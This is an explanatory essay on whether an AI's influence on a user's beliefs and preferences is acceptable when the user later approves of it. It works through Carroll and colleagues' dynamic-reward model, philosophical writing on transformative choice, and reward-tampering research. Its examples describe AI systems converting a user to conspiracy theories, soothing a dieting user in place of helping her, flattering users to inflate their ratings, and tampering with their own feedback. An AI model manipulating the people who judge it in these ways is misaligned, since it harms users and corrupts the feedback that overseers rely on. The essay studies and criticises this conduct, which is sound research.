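# Is AI influence on a user's beliefs and preferences harmful if the user later approves of it?

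## What happens when the user's standard of judgement changes

AI assistants, chatbots and recommender systems can change what people believe and want. Developers judge these systems largely by whether users rate an answer highly, come back the next day, or say afterwards that they are glad of the advice. This works well enough while the user's standard of judgement stays the same. If the system has changed that standard too, the user's approval may be one of the system's own effects, which makes it hard to know how much to rely on it.

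Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem through a simple example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Before he is converted, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe in them. Once converted, he wants the system always to show them to him, even if he later stops believing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI models could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they could lower it, which makes such a conversion more plausible.

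Bob sincerely disapproves of the AI's influence beforehand but approves of it just as sincerely afterwards. His earlier and later selves (meaning only Bob before and after the influence, with no theory of personal identity implied) disagree about what the AI should do in both periods, so it cannot satisfy them in turn. This differs from the case of someone who wants breakfast at eight but not at nine, whom a cook can satisfy by serving at eight and clearing the table at nine.

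A version of this problem predates AI assistants. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, doubted that people can rationally make a "big decision" that will change who they are, because the decision also changes the standards they judge it by. In Bob's case, someone else's system also makes the choice for him, and the company that runs it may profit more from one choice than the other.

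### Evaluation, endorsement, belief and preference

An evaluation is a person's judgement, at a given time, of how good or bad an outcome or an AI action is. Endorsement, which is narrower, is a person's approval of a change in their own beliefs or preferences. The two can easily differ. Someone can enjoy a long evening with a chatbot and later regret how it changed their opinions, or resent an argument at the time and be grateful a year later that it changed their mind. A high rating for a conversation is therefore weak evidence of endorsement.

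A test based on endorsement must also specify when the user's preferences are taken. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose "reflective endorsement" as one requirement on AI systems. They ask how much a person, judging by their preferences at the end of a course of events, would rather have had some readily available alternative. After his conversion, Bob would have no such regret, so this requirement alone would not rule the conversion out. Kanwal and Tran do combine it with other limits, including limits on manipulation.

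Bob first acquires a belief, which is a view about how things are that evidence can support or refute. He comes to accept a conspiracy theory, which Costello and colleagues define as a theory that two or more actors have coordinated in secret to achieve something, in a matter of public interest. New preferences follow from this belief. A preference is a leaning towards some outcomes over others, and no fact refutes it on its own. If Bob now thinks that the newspapers are hiding a plot, he has a reason to want more of the material that exposes it and to be glad that somebody told him. Some of these preferences depend on the belief and would disappear if he learned that there was no plot. Others, such as a liking for the company of fellow believers, might outlast it.

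AI systems can also shift people's preferences without first convincing them of a claim about the world. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), after 28 days of conversations with an AI, people were more inclined to prefer an AI for discussing personal issues if their conversations had been personal or open-ended than if they had been about non-personal topics.

If only Bob's beliefs have changed, a critic can say that his later approval rests on a mistake. If his basic preferences have changed too, he may still approve after correcting the mistake.

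Researchers differ on whether to separate beliefs from preferences. Kanwal and Tran track the state of the world, the person's preferences, and the person's beliefs about the world. All three change together, influenced by what the AI does and how its designers have set up the interaction. Carroll and colleagues put beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations into a single "cognitive state". They acknowledge that it seems strange to say a person's wants have changed when the person has only learned something new about the world. They combine these factors because a person's rating of an AI's answer reflects what the person believes and feels at the time as well as what the person wants, and current methods cannot reliably separate them. Even if methods could, they add, someone would still have to make a value judgement about whether to score a person's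 outcomes by the beliefs the person holds or by those the person would hold if correctly informed.

### A model in which the standard can move

To reason precisely about Bob, we need a way to write down his evaluations. A reward function does this by assigning a number to each outcome or action. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as the result researchers would get if they used the best available learning method to find out how the person, in their present cognitive state, would evaluate each thing that could happen.

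The best-known use of such methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's rankings of a model's answers, fit a reward function to the rankings, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), today's wider range of training techniques grew around RLHF.

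The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps. The state can change from step to step as the AI acts, but the same reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues remove that restriction. Their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP, for dynamic reward Markov decision process) has five elements, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

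- **S** is the set of states of the outside world. Bob's case needs only one, because nothing outside Bob changes.
- **Θ** (theta) is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. Bob has two, "natural" and "influenced".
- **A** is the set of actions open to the AI. Here the AI can "do nothing" or "influence", which means showing Bob the conspiracy theories.
- **T** is the transition rule. Given the present state of the world, the present cognitive state and the AI's action, it fixes the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state. In Bob's case there is no chance involved: "influence" always leads to influenced Bob, and "do nothing" always leads back to natural Bob.
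- **R_θ** is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ in Θ. Each of them can score any step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state.

The transition rule is kinder than life. One idle step restores natural Bob, whereas a real convert may stay converted for years. The last element is the important one. Because natural Bob's reward function covers steps at which Bob is already a believer, the model can express his wish that the AI leave him alone even then. These are the scores for a single step:

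| | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers because they seemed like plausible answers from a person asked to score each possibility. Nobody measured them. Natural Bob has a low opinion of conspiracy theorists, so he might well report a strong wish not to see such material, perhaps especially if he were to become one.

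Let the interaction run for H steps, and let the AI influence Bob on k of them. The total under natural Bob's reward function is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k. Each additional act of influence lowers this total by 110 points, so the best policy is never to influence him. The total under influenced Bob's reward function is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H. Each additional act of influence raises this total by 200 points, so the best policy is always to influence him. Over ten steps, constant inaction scores 100 by the first function and −1,000 by the second, while constant influence scores −1,000 and 1,000. Influencing him on half the steps scores −450 and 0, which is best by neither. A policy that reacts to Bob's present state or tosses a coin can't be best by both either, because it can only change the number of steps on which the AI influences him.

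Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous because no single policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have. The ambiguity depends on which of the two scores in each row is higher. If influenced Bob looked back with horror and scored inaction above influence, constant inaction would be best under both functions, and the ambiguity would disappear. The sizes of the scores can be compared between the two Bobs only if they use a common scale, and asking each of them for numbers does not establish one. So influenced Bob's 100 being larger than natural Bob's 10 does not show that conversion does more good overall.

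One proposed solution is to treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and write a single reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues reply that whoever writes this function must still decide which version of Bob scores each step. One option is to use Bob as he is at that step, but this gives natural Bob no say over what happens after his conversion. Another proposal is that a single true set of wants underlies both of Bob's reward functions. This may be true, but to find those wants, researchers would have to remove every bias from what Bob reports or put him in a condition in which he reports without bias, and they have no reliable way to do either.

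### Influence, measured against doing nothing

Here, "influence" means any effect of an AI system on a person's beliefs, preferences or feelings, and implies no blame. Carroll and colleagues define this effect relative to a do-nothing baseline, which is how the person would have developed if the AI had taken no action. Formally, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states that the person might pass through, compared with a policy of constant inaction.

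The definition is deliberately broad. It doesn't require intention, so a system that changes people as a side effect of pursuing something else still influences them. It covers tutors and therapy chatbots, which are meant to change their users. It also covers preventing a change. Suppose Bob's brother is about to talk him into a conspiracy theory, and the AI prevents this by showing Bob accurate evidence. Bob's views don't change, but the AI has still influenced him, because without it he would have come to believe the theory.

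The example of the brother also shows why the baseline is only a point to measure from and cannot serve as a standard of what is good for Bob. People left to themselves pick up false beliefs and bad habits, and they also grow wiser. The baseline can look neutral or innocent in the original case because inaction there happens to be what natural Bob wants.

The baseline can be hard to pin down. A feed has to display something, so it is unclear which selection of posts counts as doing nothing. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Refusing to answer Bob's question has its own effects, which may differ from those of having no chatbot at all, since he might then have asked a friend or a search engine. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should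 be more cautious about influence where the baseline is especially hard to specify.

### The same numbers in another case

The payoff table shows that Bob's two selves conflict, but it probably cannot settle the conflict, because a second case has the same table. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out. While tired, she does not want to be nudged, and she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge gets her to exercise, which leaves her energised. She then scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she will be tired again and will not want one. Carroll and colleagues call the two cases mathematically identical, yet many people who side with the earlier Bob will be inclined to side with the later Diana.

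Suppose both inclinations are right. Then no general rule based only on the model's structure can give the right answer in both cases, because the structure is the same. Always favouring the later self would lead to Bob's conversion, while always favouring the earlier self would leave Diana on the couch. Diana's case is also not clear-cut, because nudging someone who has asked to be left alone risks paternalism.

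One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly grant this, but answer that in practice it would be very hard to get every morally relevant fact from people and write it into their reward functions. Their concession seems important to me in weighing the result.

The argument is therefore a reason not to decide such cases by approval scores alone. Other facts may still distinguish Bob from Diana, such as whether the material is true or how the AI brought the change about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people's moral preferences, which also shift over time. It separates legitimate changes, which an AI should ideally take into account, from illegitimate ones, which developers might want it to ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change.

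### Harm, wrong and training

People who disagree about Bob are sometimes answering different questions. One question is whether the influence harmed his welfare, leaving him worse off than he would have been under the do-nothing baseline. His approval is relevant to that question but doesn't obviously settle it. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily because of her medical problems. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up genuinely content, but she eats badly and her health is at risk.

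Whether the influence wronged Bob depends on how the system, or the company behind it, treated him. Wrong and harm can occur separately. If a chatbot invents a document to scare a man out of a fraudulent investment, he is better off but can still fairly complain about the lie. An honest answer to a direct question may harm him without wronging him if it makes him miserable. When the question is whether Bob was wronged, his later approval is closer to forgiveness than to evidence about his welfare, and that forgiveness may not count for much if the influence itself produced it.

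Whether developers should train an AI to exert the influence is a question about a general rule, because they must choose a training objective in advance for a great many conversations they will never read. A developer could believe that the trainer did Diana good and still decline to reward systems for users' later gratitude, because the same reward would favour converting Bob. The dynamic-reward model bears most directly on this question. It shows that choosing an objective also means choosing whose evaluations count, but it does not by itself establish that Bob was harmed or wronged.

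Writers have given five main kinds of answer to cases like Bob's. Some hold that converted Bob's approval settles the matter, since he is the one who now has to live with the result. Others hold that the refusal he gave before the AI changed his mind still stands, however grateful he becomes. A third group looks at how the change came about, and asks whether the AI reasoned with Bob openly or deceived him, pressured him or bypassed his reasoning. A fourth asks whether his new beliefs are true and whether his life goes better with them. A fifth seeks a compromise, for instance by weighing Bob's earlier and later evaluations against each other or by allowing only influence that he would accept both before and after the change.

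## The view that the later judgement decides

The main reason for letting the later judgement decide is that people usually know more about a choice after living with it than they did before making it. A student who thought in September that a statistics course would waste a year can judge it better in June, after finding out what statistics is for. Similarly, when converted Bob says he is glad he saw the material, he seems better informed than natural Bob, who has not seen it.

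Education and therapy strengthen the case, because people often value them only afterwards. In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard discusses Gerald Dworkin's account of when parents may overrule their children. Dworkin describes such decisions as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom, and calls this later approval "future-oriented consent". Howard's example is piano lessons. A child who dreads them does not yet value what musical literacy would give her, so her parents can only predict that she will. An AI tutor that never went beyond what its pupils already wanted could teach them little.

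Dismissing converted Bob's approval also looks paternalistic, because he is an adult talking about his own life. The fact that an AI caused his new views is not enough reason to dismiss it. As Howard observes, all our values have causes in our circumstances, relationships and bodies. People who learn that their love of music came from a particular teacher wouldn't usually give it up for that reason.

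The charge of paternalism counts against an AI that quietly sets about changing Bob back after he has converted, but it does not justify converting him in the first place. Before the conversion, respecting Bob's present view means respecting the view of natural Bob, who has asked the AI to leave him alone.

### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known standard of this kind comes from public policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) links this standard to the liberal political tradition, because the standard gives authority to choosers' own judgements. Deferring to choosers might show them respect, and it might promote their welfare insofar as they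 are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off.

The standard works well for a default pension contribution. Ten years after an employer enrols its staff, they can say whether they are glad of the savings, and their idea of a comfortable old age is much the same as it was at the start. The standard works less well when the choice changes the person who later judges it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches people what that kind of experience is like, which they could not have learned without it, and changes things like their core preferences and life goals. Parenthood is a common example. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had.

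For choices like these, Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the standard gives no unique answer, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. A couple who had a child may be glad they did, but they might also have been glad to be childless at fifty. Their approval of the life they have doesn't show how the two lives rank. Paul and Sunstein think that criteria based on welfare may settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods involved have any common measure. Asking people which preferences they would prefer to have doesn't obviously help, since these higher-order preferences can also differ before and after the choice, according to *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*.

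### Scoring Bob by the moment or by the end

A developer building an AI on this view would have to specify which later judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues formalise two options. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the evaluation the person holds at that step, on the grounds that only the person living through a moment should judge it. *Final reward* scores every step by the evaluation the person holds at the end. The rationale is that people generally refine their wants over time, so their last evaluation should be their best.

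Write θₜ for the person's cognitive state at the start of step t, counting from zero, and θ_H for their state after the last of H steps. The AI then maximises the expected value of one of these totals:

- **Real-time reward:** the sum over all steps of R_θₜ(step t)
- **Final reward:** the sum over all steps of R_θ_H(step t)

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, with the same scores as before. Under real-time reward, the first act of influence scores −100 because natural Bob still judges it. Every further act scores 100 because influenced Bob now does the judging. Constant influence therefore totals 100H − 200, while constant inaction totals 10H because natural Bob scores it at 10 a step. Under final reward, influenced Bob scores every step if the AI has converted him by the end, so the first act also scores 100 and constant influence totals 100H.

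| Steps | Real-time: do nothing | Real-time: influence | Final: do nothing | Final: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

In every row, either always doing nothing or always influencing does at least as well as any mixture of the two. Under real-time reward, doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, and influence scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. Natural Bob's objection reduces the AI's total reward only once, and the AI can soon make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a wider class of cases when the interaction is long enough.

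Under final reward, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him even at one step, by 100 to 10. Natural Bob's objection doesn't lower the AI's score, because the scores are added up after the AI has changed him. The hindsight argument assumes that people's evaluations improve with time, which is plausible when they change through ordinary experience. But here the AI can choose which evaluation comes last, and it gets a higher total by choosing one that is easy to satisfy.

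Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so both totals also favour nudging her off the couch once the interaction is long enough. Anyone who thinks her trainer should nudge her may count this in the view's favour, but the same grounds would also justify giving Bob conspiracy theories.

### Alice and her assistant

Bob's conversion is an extreme example, and its numbers are invented. Alice is closer to an ordinary user. In Carroll and colleagues' story, she asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If this were all that happened, many people would say that the assistant should place the order, because she gave the instruction and has now withdrawn it.

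Carroll and colleagues then add that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, so it soothed her worries instead of encouraging good habits. Alice, now content, endorses what it did, but when she first asked for help, she might have found this outcome horrifying and the soothing manipulative.

Alice wants fast food at the end of both versions and approves of an assistant that supplies it, so anyone who lets the later judgement decide must treat the two versions alike. She eats badly in both, so her diet alone can't explain why people feel a difference between them. In the longer version, the assistant's job was to satisfy Alice, and it did this partly by changing what it took to satisfy her. Her contentment may also come from expecting less of her own health, which makes it a doubtful sign of how well she is doing.

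A defender could reply that worry is a burden, and that a friend who talked Alice out of it might do her a favour. This is a fair point, but the reason it gives for soothing Alice is that relief from anxiety is good for people. A doctor could weigh that relief against the risk to her health without asking whether she approves.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad of it afterwards, and letting the later judgement decide turns this habit into a rule. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an example in which this reasoning works well. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad the next day if she works, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means that she will prefer, all things considered, what happened to what would otherwise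 have happened, which she can do without feeling cheerful.

The same reasoning can clearly go wrong. Harman imagines a drug that would warp her perceptions so that she made choices that seriously harmed her and was happy with them. She also imagines an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery. She can predict that she would be glad she had taken the drug or gone on the expedition, but this gives her no reason to do either. If the conspiracy theory is false, Bob's gladness is like the gladness Harman would feel about the expedition.

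A defender can accept this and count only later approval that is reasonable and free of misleading evidence. Harman's main argument applies even to this restricted view. A fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. If she does, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited, and her preference will be reasonable and not based on a false belief. Even so, she should wait, because having a child now would make it much harder to get a good education and she would be a better-prepared mother later. Her love will make it reasonable to be glad that the child exists, but she does not have that love yet, so it cannot make conceiving now a reasonable choice.

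Harman argues similarly about parents who could choose an implant that would let their deaf baby hear. If they refuse it, they will come to love a deaf adult whose character deafness has helped to shape, and they will reasonably not wish for somebody different. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant. Her verdict is controversial because this case, unlike the teenager's, relies on her claim that it is worse to be deaf than to be hearing. Many deaf people reject that claim, and Howard does not share it.

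Joining the Army Reserves is the closest of Harman's cases to an AI changing someone's preferences. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these traits. Harman argues that this later approval is not a good reason to join, because it would come from a character that the army had given her and that she does not have when she decides.

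These cases count against a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably believes that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know or evaluate things. A parallel principle about beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs aim at the truth whenever a person holds them, and if the truth stays the same, a later self who is at least as well informed is a kind of expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer can depend on whom a person loves and who she has become, both of which change.

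So it matters whether an AI has changed a belief or a basic preference. If it shows a user sound evidence and she changes her mind, there is some reason to trust her later view over her earlier one. But if it gives her a new taste or loyalty, her later approval may be reasonable and still not be a reason to have given it to her.

Most of Harman's cases involve love for a particular person, and one could object that an AI that changes someone's tastes creates no such attachment. Harman replies to a similar objection that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to think it holds in the remaining cases. This shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that later gladness misleads in those cases too. Attachments can also form in less intimate ways. Bob may make friends among his fellow believers and be glad he converted because he would never have met them otherwise.

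Harman still thinks that later gladness is typically good evidence that one should do something, though other facts can defeat it. In the example of the paper, the value of getting the work done explains both why she will be glad and why she should do it. The evidence fails if her gladness would be unreasonable or would result from misleading evidence. It also fails if she would be glad only out of attachment to someone, or because she could no longer identify with the person she would otherwise have been. People who don't know that such a fact applies may reason well and simply be unlucky, but a developer who knows that its system changes users' standards of judgement does not have this excuse.

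Asking people why they are glad can help us judge their approval. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that people's reports about the value of their lives are generally worth relying on, but that a listener should probe the reasons behind them. A mother may say that parenthood improved her life only because without it she would not have this child. That is weak evidence about which life would have been better for her. Her report is much stronger evidence if she has considered the benefits and drawbacks of parenthood and how she would otherwise have lived.

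People who survey AI users could apply the same test. If Diana is glad of the nudges because she sleeps better and her back no longer hurts, she probably wanted those benefits before the nudges began. But if Bob is glad because he thinks he now knows who really runs the newspapers, his approval depends on the belief in dispute.

### Comparing all the later selves

The people in Harman's 2009 cases mostly reason from how they themselves will feel. Howard considers people who decide for somebody else and justify the decision by predicting that the other person will be glad. Their position is closer to that of a company whose AI decides what Bob sees.

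Howard takes one of her cases from John Rawls. A psychiatrist is deciding whether to give a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. The patient may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. Howard sees a danger of circularity, because the psychiatrist would be justifying the treatment by the patient's later approval when she will approve only because he treated her.

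Still, Howard thinks Rawls reaches his conclusion too quickly. The patient may have developed new values since the treatment and be able to give independent reasons for them, in which case her approval is more than a symptom. By the same reasoning, a converted Bob who could defend his views on their merits would be in a stronger position than one who could only report having them.

Howard thinks a decision-maker should predict how the person would feel about each option after living with it, and that the mistake is to consider only one. If the person would reasonably be glad of one option and would reasonably regret the alternative, the two attitudes together can justify choosing the first, but gladness alone cannot.

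One of her examples is the writer A. J. Liebling's story of an old clown of the Fratellini family, who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown's gladness is suspect, because people who have lost most of their options often learn to like what remains. If his father had left his legs alone, he would have been glad of that too, and we wouldn't have the same reason to doubt it. Bob's scores determine his place in the following comparison.

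| Decision | Attitude if it goes ahead | Attitude if it does not | Option favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Sorry | Working |
| Breaking the clown's legs | Glad, perhaps for want of other options | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Giving a deaf baby an implant | Glad | Glad | Neither |
| Showing Bob conspiracy theories | Glad | Glad | Neither |

If the AI converts Bob, he will value having been influenced at 100 and having been left alone at −100. If it leaves him alone, he will value that at 10 and having been influenced at −100. He would be glad either way, so his later gladness favours neither option. A company that defends the conversion by citing his gratitude must also consider that he would have been just as willing to thank it for doing nothing. Howard concludes that the decision-maker has to keep deliberating on other grounds, not that two such options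 must be equally good.

Bob's approval alone does not show what the conversion did to his judgement. Someone might compare converted Bob to the clown and say that Bob's gladness is the suspect one, perhaps because he no longer trusts any source that could correct him. The comparison would then favour leaving him alone, but this argument relies on the conversion's effect on his judgement.

Diana's scores give the same result as Bob's, because tired Diana is glad that the trainer has left her on the couch. In real life, she might wish the next morning that it had nudged her. That regret would shift Howard's comparison towards the nudge, but it can't arise in the model, where inaction always returns Diana to the same tired state. Whether her case differs from Bob's may therefore depend partly on how each of them would eventually feel about having been left alone.

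Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else. The question arises again with an AI company, because Bob is an adult who has already given his answer, while a baby needs somebody to decide for it.

### If the numbers are right

A defender can try to break the tie by asking which Bob would be more glad. Influenced Bob gives 100 points to what he gets, while natural Bob gives only 10. The defender says that if these numbers are right, then converting Bob is right, and distaste for conspiracy theories is no argument against it. Final reward amounts to this rule, since it compares the score each possible later Bob would give his own history.

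Both Howard and Harman reject choosing whatever would make someone more glad. In one of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad, and the thought of the child not existing will be unbearable. If she does not, she will also be glad, but less intensely, because people feel less strongly about having been prudent than about someone they love. The difference in intensity gives her no reason to have the child. Something similar may hold for Bob, since few people regularly feel grateful that they are not conspiracy theorists.

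Carroll and colleagues answer that defending real-time reward requires two disputed assumptions. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of how good each step is. The second is that scores given by different selves are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues use sums in their own proposals, so their objection rests mainly on the second assumption.

The result depends on the scale of Bob's scores. Suppose natural Bob multiplies both of his scores by 20, giving 200 to inaction and −2,000 to influence. His preference between them and the ratio of the scores stay the same. But under final reward, inaction now earns 200 points a step and influence earns 100, so inaction wins at every length. Under real-time reward, the AI never makes up the points it loses with the first act of influence. The defender therefore needs a reason to use one scale rather than the other, and Bob's preferences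 don't provide one.

The defender might reply that if conversion were really so bad, natural Bob should have given it a worse score when more steps were at stake. Over ten steps of real-time reward, he would have to score the first act of influence below −800 to prevent his conversion. If he chooses −900, constant influence totals 0, and doing nothing wins with 100. But influenced Bob can exaggerate too. If he raises his score for influence from 100 to 200, the total for constant influence rises to 900, and natural Bob has to go lower still. Each can keep responding to the other in this way, so the outcome depends on which Bob exaggerated last. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

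Real-time reward can also go wrong when nobody exaggerates. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence raises their scores to 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. For instance, an assistant might flatter a user into a generous mood in which she rates everything 20 points higher, even though in either mood she would rather it didn't flatter her.

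Over three steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to flatter her twice and then stop. This earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points, against 15 for never flattering her. By her original evaluations, the flattery scores 5 and inaction scores 15. By her generous evaluations, the flattery scores 65 and inaction 75. Both her original and her generous self would therefore prefer that the assistant do nothing, but an assistant maximising real-time reward would flatter her.

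Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect this agreement. A determined defender could insist that the generous mood is worth having whatever the user thinks of how she got there. That is a possible view about welfare, but a defender who takes it no longer defers to people's own judgement, and that deference was what made the later self attractive as an authority.

### Adding Bob's state of mind to the model

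Real-time reward can also seem like the natural default once a designer includes Bob's cognitive state in the state of the world, because his present evaluation is then the obvious choice for the single reward function.

However, Bob's "present evaluation" could mean his evaluation at the start of a step or at the end. The difference matters most for the first act of influence, which turns natural Bob into influenced Bob. Natural Bob scores that act at −100, while influenced Bob scores it at 100, so using the later score makes influence better than inaction from the first step.

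Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result: for any rule that assigns a total score to a whole course of events, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with exactly the same best policies. Its state includes the full history, and its only reward comes at the last step and equals the total score. This works whether influenced Bob or natural Bob does the scoring, so a designer can write either choice as a single reward function, but must first decide whose scores to use.

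## The view that the earlier judgement decides

If Bob's later approval is suspect because the AI produced it, the obvious alternative is to go by what he thought beforehand. Natural Bob knows less about conspiracy theories than converted Bob does, but only natural Bob formed his opinion of them without the AI's influence.

Ordinary practice about consent also supports giving Bob's earlier refusal priority over his later approval. A surgeon asks before operating, and a patient's gratitude afterwards does not excuse a surgeon who never asked.

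The view also appeals to developers for a practical reason. If the scores come from Bob as he was before the AI influenced him, the AI can't alter them by changing him, so it seems to gain nothing by trying.

### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release. When he begs, they row on. Most readers think the crew was right to follow his earlier order rather than his later pleas.

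People make similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people enforce rules on themselves, often with outside help. Alice did something like this when she told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An AI can commit to such a plan more credibly than Alice can, but only if she cannot switch it off.

But Ulysses knew what the song would do to him and that the effect would pass once the ship was out of earshot. His order covered a single request during a short part of the voyage, and an hour later he would have agreed that it was a good order. Alice's instruction has no end date, and in the meantime her doctor might revise the diagnosis, or she might decide at eighty that she would rather enjoy her meals. An assistant that still refused would be holding her to a decision she had good reason to change.

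The AI's role also differs between the two cases. With Alice, it is like the crew and has to refuse something she is asking for now, whereas with natural Bob, it is like the Sirens and only has to keep quiet. Leaving Bob alone is much easier to justify because it doesn't override anyone.

### Two ways to score by the earlier self

Carroll and colleagues formalise two versions of the view. *Initial reward* scores every step by the evaluation the person holds at the start. *Natural-shifts reward* allows for the fact that people change anyway, and scores each step by the evaluation the person would have held at that point under the do-nothing baseline. With θ₀ for the person's starting state, the AI maximises the expected value of one of these totals:

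- **Initial reward:** the sum over all steps of R_θ₀(step t)
- **Natural-shifts reward:** the sum over all steps of R_θ(step t), averaged over the states θ that the person might have been in at step t if the AI had done nothing

Initial reward resembles training an AI against a reward function that developers learned once, at the start, and then left fixed.

If Bob starts out natural, the two totals are the same. He would stay natural without the AI, so both totals score every step by natural Bob's preferences, and the AI does best by never influencing him. The totals differ for people who would have changed without the AI. For example, a sixteen-year-old who finds politics boring may come to care about it by twenty. Initial reward would still score her news assistant by her tastes at sixteen, while natural-shifts reward would use the tastes she would have had at each age without the assistant.

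When the baseline is uncertain, natural-shifts reward can favour showing Bob conspiracy theories even if he would probably not have come to believe them on his own. Suppose Bob, left alone, would have a 40 per cent chance of being a believer at some later step. The average score for inaction at that step is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100), or −34. The average for influence is 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100, or −20, so the AI does better by influencing him. With Bob's scores, influence scores higher whenever the chance is above about 35 per cent. This happens because converted Bob's scores are larger, so the result depends, as it did under real-time reward, on the unproven assumption that both sets of scores share a common scale.

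### Early attempts to remove the incentive

Earlier versions of both rules appeared in research from 2020 to 2022, before chat assistants were widely used. Researchers wanted to stop an AI from raising its score by changing the standard it was judged by, and they tested their ideas mainly in small simulated worlds.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) studied reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its rewards. In their running example, an agent on a grid gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. If it could rewrite this rule, it might score more without delivering more diamonds. One type of reward tampering is feedback tampering, in which the system influences how its reward function is trained or updated. Converting Bob so that he gives higher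 ratings looks like an example of feedback tampering.

One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by a frozen copy of its present reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting its reward function, because the frozen copy still assigns diamonds and rocks the same rewards. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is essentially initial reward, with the starting point reset each time the agent plans. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when the agent undermines the conditions under which its actual reward function should match the intended one. The comparison with Bob is imperfect, because they assume that there is an intended reward function, while people disagree about which of Bob's evaluations is the intended one.

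Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, considered an agent that learns what to aim for while already acting on it. They compare it to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, banker or doctor, where banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call this learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does changes the goal it can expect to learn on average, and *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, if the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals an answer that already exists.

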